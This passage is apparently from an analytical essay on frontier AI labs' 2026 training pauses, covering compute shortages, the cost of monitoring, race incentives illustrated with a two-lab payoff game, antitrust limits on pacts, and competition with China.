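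OpenAI did not give up any hardware. In the same month as the first pause, it agreed to lease the Ohio data centre backed by Nvidia's guarantee. It could also use idle training chips for other work. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. No evidence connects this shortage of computing capacity with the decision to pause, but it would have made a pause in training easier to accept.

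Some of the new safeguards also increase demand for chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers. To monitor all of that work, the company must either do about 17 per cent less of it or use a fifth more computing. Taking safety more seriously can therefore give a lab a stronger reason to lobby for hardware.

### If one lab stops alone

The labs' main argument against stopping alone is that others would take the lead. In June, Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

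A simple game with invented payoffs shows why a careful lab might keep racing. Suppose each of two labs gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both get more if both slow down than if both race. A law that took more than 1 from any lab that raced would reverse the choice, because racing would then give a lab less than the 3 it gets by slowing down when its rival does, and less than the 1 it gets by slowing down when its rival races.

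The argument against one lab slowing down alone therefore also supports lobbying for limits that bind everyone. Both labs accept this up to a point. Amodei's pacing plan includes common limits among companies in democracies, and Altman told Fortune that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026).

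Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private pact, because an agreement among rivals to train fewer models could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety. The labs can still ask for a law, since American courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition.

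Sacks, who had left the White House by then, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a refusal would show the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge is partly unfair, because a company can sincerely want a rule that it would be foolish to follow alone. It is more useful as a reason to look closely at which rules the companies request.

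Competition with China limits how strict an American rule could be. Amodei wrote that if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. A law that delayed each new generation of models by three months would use up a nine-month lead after three generations, unless China slowed down too or export controls widened the gap. This leaves room for a modest binding limit in the United States, at least for a year or two.

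Anthropic backed three chip bills that the White House opposed, so political difficulty alone does not explain why it has not drafted a bill to limit domestic computing. The Trump administration's resistance to regulation may still have made such a limit look hopeless in 2026. The labs may want the chips. They may also think that a hardware cap would harm customers and safety research as much as it slowed dangerous work. If so, they could propose a limit on the share of a lab's computing used to make models more capable, and let embedded evaluators like those Amodei has promised to admit check the figures.
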